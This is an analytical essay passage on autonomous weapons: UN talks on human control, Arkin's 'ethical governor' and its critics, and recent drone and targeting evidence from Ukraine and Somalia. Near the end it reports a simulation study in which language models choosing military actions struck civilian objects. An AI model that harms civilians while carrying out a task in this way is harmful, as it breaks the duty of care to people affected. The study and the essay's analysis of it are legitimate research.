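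The directive is also only departmental policy, so it doesn't cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones, and other countries have no duty to follow it. In 2013 Nash judged it a step forward but said it had loopholes. It is also easier to change than a treaty. A presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days (Tan, 2026, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*). Donald Trump signed the memorandum in June, so the new version was due by early September (NOTUS, *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). By late September the government had not published one.

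The main practical argument the United States makes against a binding minimum of human control is that its adversaries might not observe one. This is a serious concern, since a treaty doesn't bind governments that stay out of it, and some that join may cheat. But the same concern applies to most restrictions on weapons, including the 1995 ban on blinding lasers.

### Both nouns in the Geneva draft

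Diplomats in Geneva tried to satisfy both sides with the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". "Context-appropriate" was a concession to the American view that the right level varies, and the phrase included both the American term, "judgement", and the campaigners' term, "control". According to Mako and Al-Thani, over 70 states supported either that phrase or "meaningful human control" as a binding standard in March 2026.

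The American delegation rejected "human control" at that meeting and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. This wording is weaker because good faith and care describe the commander's attitude, and a conscientious commander can still know very little about where a weapon will strike. "Control" at least raises the question of what the weapon will do after launch.

The July 2026 draft kept both words. ICRC (2026) welcomed the "requirement for human judgement and control" in paragraph 36 and four measures to put it into practice. Other paragraphs prohibited using weapons whose effects people could not anticipate and limit as the law requires, and called for systems to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

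Some of this did not survive. UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office, lists a revised draft from 3 September, the day before the group adopted its report. On the final day, Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported that resistance from the two countries had put agreement in doubt. The fullest account of what followed comes from the Washington Post, which relied on documents and three people with knowledge of the talks. 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, summarised it for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. In a closed meeting, American and Russian diplomats had several safeguards removed:

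- a requirement that systems operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way
- a call to consider ethics when using AI weapons
- human review, before a strike, of military targets identified by an AI system

Each of the two countries brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

The first deletion is hard to explain as a dispute about the word "control". In 2018 American officials had described reliable engineering, and weapons that "function as anticipated", as central to their own directive. If the account is accurate, they were unwilling to accept in an international text, even a non-binding one, what they already required at home. This suggests that the deeper American objection is to international standards, and that replacing "control" with another word would not have resolved it.

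The adopted report still refers to both control and judgment, but governments disagree about the effect of those references. According to the United Nations transcript of the September session, Türkiye said that they "do not establish new legal standards" and don't require constant direct human control. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch said that the report didn't reflect all the progress made in the talks but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The organization urged governments to agree to start those negotiations at the CCW's review conference in November.

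Diplomats from the treaty's 128 member states could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban, Ziegler (2026) reported on 21 November in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

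## Would autonomous weapons protect civilians better?

Article 36 and the American officials disagree about the word "control", but both expect people to judge whether an attack is lawful. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, doubts that people are good enough at this. He has worked, with some funding from the US Army, on armed robots that might one day obey the law of war better than soldiers do. If he is right, requiring human control could lead to more civilian deaths.

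### Arkin's argument

Arkin made his case in 2010 in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* and developed it three years later in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*. It has four steps:

- Wars will continue, and soldiers will go on abusing civilians and making fatal mistakes, as they have throughout history.
- Robots need not share the weaknesses behind many of these failures, such as fear, anger and the instinct to protect themselves.
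- Robots could therefore come to follow humanitarian law better than soldiers do, though not perfectly.
- If they do, fewer civilians will die, and armies may have a "moral imperative" to use them.

A soldier who can't tell whether an approaching figure is armed may shoot, because waiting could be fatal. Arkin argues that a robot can wait until the identification is more certain, because a commander can accept its loss. His other example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He attributes the mistake partly to "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress make new information fit what they already believe. He also expects robots to have better sensors, to combine information faster, and to report crimes committed by the soldiers beside them.

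Some of these advantages don't depend on autonomy. A remotely piloted robot can carry the same sensors, and its operator is in no physical danger either. The fair comparison is between an autonomous robot and a piloted one, so Arkin's examples of frightened soldiers under fire overstate the benefit of autonomy. He partly answers this objection by noting that abuses also occur with drones under direct human control, and he worries that distance makes killing feel less real.

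Arkin pointed out that Human Rights Watch had called the use of precision-guided munitions in cities a moral imperative. He thought it inconsistent for the organisation to demand a ban on autonomous weapons before research had shown whether they protect civilians better. But a person normally chooses the target of a guided bomb, so Human Rights Watch could welcome the bomb's accuracy and still object to a machine choosing the target.

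### What the survey of American troops shows

Arkin's main recent evidence about soldiers comes from a survey that an Army mental health team carried out in Iraq in 2006. According to Harben (2007), in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*, the team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines, and asked about ethics for the first time. Arkin lists twelve findings, including these:

- About 10% of soldiers and Marines reported mistreating non-combatants, by needlessly damaging property or by hitting or kicking someone.
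- Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect.
- 17% agreed with treating all non-combatants as insurgents.
- Asked whether they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant, 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines did not agree.

Troops who were very angry or had seen heavy combat were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating people, which fits Arkin's view that emotion is partly to blame.

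The survey is good evidence that a minority of troops mistreated civilians and that many more might have tolerated it. But none of these figures measures unlawful killing, and several measure only attitudes. An official said in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* that troops with hostile thoughts had not acted on them. Her claim is hard to reconcile with the 10% who admitted mistreating people, but she was right to distinguish attitudes from conduct.

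Troops who "did not agree" that they would report a comrade may have been undecided, but *Warfare* (2026), citing the figures as support for autonomous weapons, describes them as the share who "would not report" one. The figures are also uncertain. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, say that 44% of soldiers in the same survey would report such a killing or injury, whereas Arkin's figure implies about 55%.

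Warner and colleagues also found that soldiers' conduct may be easier to improve than Arkin suggests. Officers in one infantry brigade in Iraq led 60- to 90-minute ethics discussions using clips from war films. Before the training, 13.6% of 397 soldiers reported needlessly damaging property, compared with 5.0% of 421 soldiers about three months after it. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%. The study had no untrained comparison group, so other changes during the deployment may explain part of the improvement. Still, anyone who wants to show that robots do better should compare them with well-trained soldiers.

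### How the ethical governor would work

Arkin's proposed safeguard is the ethical governor, a software component between the part of a robot that proposes an action and the parts that carry it out. He named it after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. Suppose the robot proposes to fire at a lorry:

1. The sensors classify the lorry and attach a degree of certainty. If the certainty is below a threshold that people chose before the mission, the robot may not fire, but it can move to get a better view.
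2. The governor checks a list of prohibitions, which engineers have translated from the law of war and the rules of engagement into logical statements. One violation, such as firing too close to a protected cultural site, is enough to block the shot.
3. The governor checks for a positive obligation to attack. As Arkin explains in a chapter published by UNODA (2017), this has to come from a human commander. Without it, the robot holds its fire.
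4. The governor compares weapons and firing positions, looking for the least destructive way to destroy the lorry. If the expected damage is too great for the military value of the target, it tries a less powerful weapon. If no option is acceptable, the robot does not fire.

The first step assumes that the robot can reliably tell a military lorry from a civilian one, which is much of what critics doubt. The last step needs a value for how much civilian harm is too much, which Article 36 had argued nobody can state in general. Somebody would still have to choose that value, so the governor would not remove the moral judgment from proportionality. An engineer or officer would make that judgment earlier, knowing less about the particular attack.

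Arkin did not claim to have solved these problems. His laboratory tested a prototype only in simulation, and he called the work "baby-steps".

### The limits Arkin accepts

In *Counterpoint*, Arkin (2015) recommends autonomous weapons only for specialised missions such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding a perimeter. In such missions a robot needs only what he calls "bounded morality", meaning good behaviour in the situations it was built for. He wants robots that work alongside soldiers and that people can override. He even describes meaningful human control as "something everyone wants".

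He also prefers to use these weapons in intense wars between states, where civilians are less likely to be present, rather than in counterinsurgencies. This restriction makes sense, but it weakens his use of the survey. The troops in Iraq were fighting insurgents, so much of his best evidence of human misconduct comes from the kind of war in which he would not use the robots.

Arkin supports a moratorium on developing and deploying autonomous weapons until researchers find out whether the weapons can reduce civilian deaths. He thinks a ban would end the inquiry too early, though he is "not averse" to one if that goal proves unattainable. For now his position is close to the campaigners', since both oppose fielding the weapons. He also argued in 2013 that a ban seemed unenforceable, but a moratorium would be about as hard to enforce.

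### What would human control add to a lawful weapon?

In their 2015 primer, Horowitz and Scharre pose the challenge more generally, asking what problem would remain if a future weapon met every requirement of distinction and proportionality. Some people value meaningful human control as a way to ensure that armies obey existing law. Others take what Horowitz and Scharre call a "maximalist" position and would prohibit any weapon without it, even one that could be used lawfully. Nash took this position in Geneva in May 2014.

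They found three possible answers in the debate. One is accountability, because a weapon might malfunction and strike the wrong targets with no one to blame. Another is moral responsibility, because weighing civilian deaths against a military advantage is a moral decision as well as a legal one. The last is controllability, because a weapon that is lawful when it works might fail and attack many wrong targets.

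The worries about accountability and controllability both concern malfunctions. They are good reasons to want human control over any real weapon, but they weaken as weapons become more reliable. Only the argument from moral responsibility would still apply to a weapon that never failed, and Nash and Article 36 rely mostly on that argument.

### How Nash and Article 36 replied

Nash discussed Arkin in *Interview on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (September 2013), which Article 36 reprinted from the magazine *Dazed and Confused*. He called Arkin "certainly not pro killer robots" and fairly summarised his view that engineers should, if they can, build a governor that applies humanitarian law as well as a person does. He then dismissed this as a "dream of the perfect, friendly killer robot". But Arkin had already written that he did not expect perfection, and his argument depends only on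 robots doing less harm than soldiers do.

Nash's better reply was that whoever decides to use lethal force should be a moral agent, which a machine is not. Arkin agrees that his robots would not be moral agents and says a human must always bear responsibility for their use. He could therefore answer that the commander who sends the robot is the moral agent. Nash wanted more than that, and called for a treaty requiring, for every attack, a person "looking at that target and making that decision". This is stricter than the policy paper of that April, in which Article 36 accepted that one attack could include several objects.

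Nash also repeated Article 36's point from April that the law has force because people choose to comply with it. He gave the example of a soldier who decides not to kill a civilian. In his view, a machine that spares the same civilian because of its programming adds nothing to the law's force.

However, a government that installs a governor has also chosen to comply with the law, and so has a commander who uses a weapon with one instead of a cruder weapon. People would make fewer such choices, and make them earlier. This would not obviously weaken the law, just as speed limits don't seem to lose their authority when lorries have speed limiters.

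In his 2016 paper, Moyes made the stronger argument that machines "don't apply legal rules". A weapon that strikes heat patterns typical of armoured vehicles is only running a process, and it is the commander who applies the law, by anticipating what that process will do. Additional Protocol I addresses its rules on precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which Moyes reads as meaning people. In Article 36's view, programming the judgment into a machine would abandon a duty that the law gives to humans, however capable machines become.

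This establishes who has to judge an attack but not who would judge it best, and Arkin could accept most of it. A commander could decide that an attack on a column of vehicles is lawful, then launch a weapon whose governor adds protection by holding fire if an ambulance drives up. Moyes and Arkin need to disagree only about a weapon that moves from one attack to the next without a new human judgment.

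### Must defenders of human control accept more civilian deaths?

Nash also doubted that robots could follow humanitarian law. Better technology could resolve that doubt but could not meet his demand for a moral agent. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2016) examined both kinds of objection and found the case for autonomous weapons stronger than critics had acknowledged.

He agreed with critics that cities and counterinsurgencies were too difficult for robots. A robot would have to tell a rifle from a folded umbrella, and even a real rifle is little evidence that a man is a fighter where men carry weapons as a matter of honour. An unconscious, wounded soldier can look like one lying in ambush. Letting the robot ask a person for help in hard cases would not solve the problem, because a robot with poor judgment may not recognise a hard case. Computers have become much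 better at recognising objects and reasoning since 2016, so these doubts need testing against current systems.

Sparrow thought the task much easier in settings with few civilians, such as submarine warfare, air combat or attacks on air defences. He thought robots might even do better than people there, although recognising an enemy who has surrendered or can no longer fight would still be hard. He concluded that autonomous weapons are not inherently indiscriminate.

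Sparrow nevertheless rejected "better than humans" as the test. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants is not excused because others typically kill three. Sparrow argued that Arkin's standard works only if the number of civilian deaths is all that matters. This is a fair point about blame, but it seems less persuasive as a guide to choosing weapons. If both available options will kill some civilians, a commander needs a very good reason to pick the one that will kill more.

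Sparrow's own reason for a ban is respect for the enemy. He drew on the philosopher Thomas Nagel to argue that even in war, killing must be compatible with acknowledging the other person's humanity. If a robot does the killing, he argued, nobody has decided that this person should die. But he admitted that a robot may be only a tool, and that an officer who fires a cruise missile at a point 1,000 kilometres away doesn't know the victims either. He therefore relied instead on shared social understandings. Most people, he argued, feel that sending a robot to kill someone treats that person like vermin. He thought this was enough to justify a ban, but conceded that the case was "(much) weaker" than critics might like.

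Much of Sparrow's case rests on shared understandings, which can change. If robots visibly saved civilians, public revulsion at them might fade, and that part of his case would fail.

If Arkin turns out to be right, someone who treats human control as an absolute requirement must sometimes accept more civilian deaths. Suppose a set of attacks would kill 30 civilians under human control but 20 if autonomous weapons carried them out, and that adding human judgment would remove this benefit. Requiring that judgment would then mean ten more deaths. A defender could avoid this result by treating human control as very important but not absolute, and making exceptions where there is good evidence that autonomous weapons would kill fewer civilians.

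Critics can also answer Arkin in terms of casualties. His claim concerns how well robots behave in an attack, but total civilian deaths also depend on how many attacks there are. Sparrow thinks robotic weapons of all kinds make war more likely, because governments risk fewer of their own soldiers. A weapon that halves the civilian deaths in each attack but triples the number of attacks would kill 50% more civilians. Arkin lists the lower threshold for war among the objections he believes he can answer, but better targeting software alone would not resolve it.

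### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

When Nash made his case, autonomous weapons had no documented victims. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), relaying the New York Times, reports that the drone killed three people in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples 2026), from a peace campaigner's newsletter, adds that the drone's software picked out propane tanks at a petrol station, but the drone missed them, hit a wall and killed people sheltering nearby. Investigators found no antenna, so nobody could have called off the attack. A machine without fear or anger still killed these civilians, but one incident doesn't show how often such drones do so, and piloted drones miss too.

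Ruberry (2026) reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that the drone ran on an Nvidia minicomputer available through resale markets. Armed forces can therefore build such weapons from ordinary parts, without anything like Arkin's governor.

Human control has not protected civilians in southern Ukraine either. Poberezhnyi (2026), in *The human safari*, describes operators who watch through a drone's camera until impact and use its precision to hunt civilians. Conflict Intelligence Team, a group that investigates the war, counts 1,376 people killed and 10,089 injured by drone strikes in 2025, but does not separate piloted from autonomous drones. The group thinks that senior Russian commanders probably support the campaign against civilians in the Kherson region. These attacks support Arkin's premise about human abuses, but they make his remedy look less useful, because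 commanders who want civilians dead would not install a governor and could use robots to avoid the risk that a soldier refuses.

Research on AI that helps people choose targets is not encouraging, though it doesn't test Arkin's claim directly. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, examines the early use of Project Maven, an American military AI programme, in Somalia. Civilian harm increased after the programme's introduction, and Shabibi found no evidence that the AI had reduced it. The timing doesn't show that Maven caused the increase, and people still carried out the strikes.

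Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) ran 90 simulated crises in which three language models, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, chose military actions. All three attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. The number of civilian strikes depended heavily on the model, averaging 3.47 per simulation for LLaMA-3.1 and 0.90 for Gemini-2.5. But the study used off-the-shelf models rather than software built around legal constraints, and it did not compare them with human officers.

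None of this evidence compares autonomous with human targeting under similar conditions, so Arkin's claim remains a projection. In 2017 he thought ethical software for the battlefield was probably "a decade or two away". A fair test would compare autonomous weapons with piloted ones that have the same sensors and attack the same kinds of target, and would count both the attacks and the civilians killed in each.
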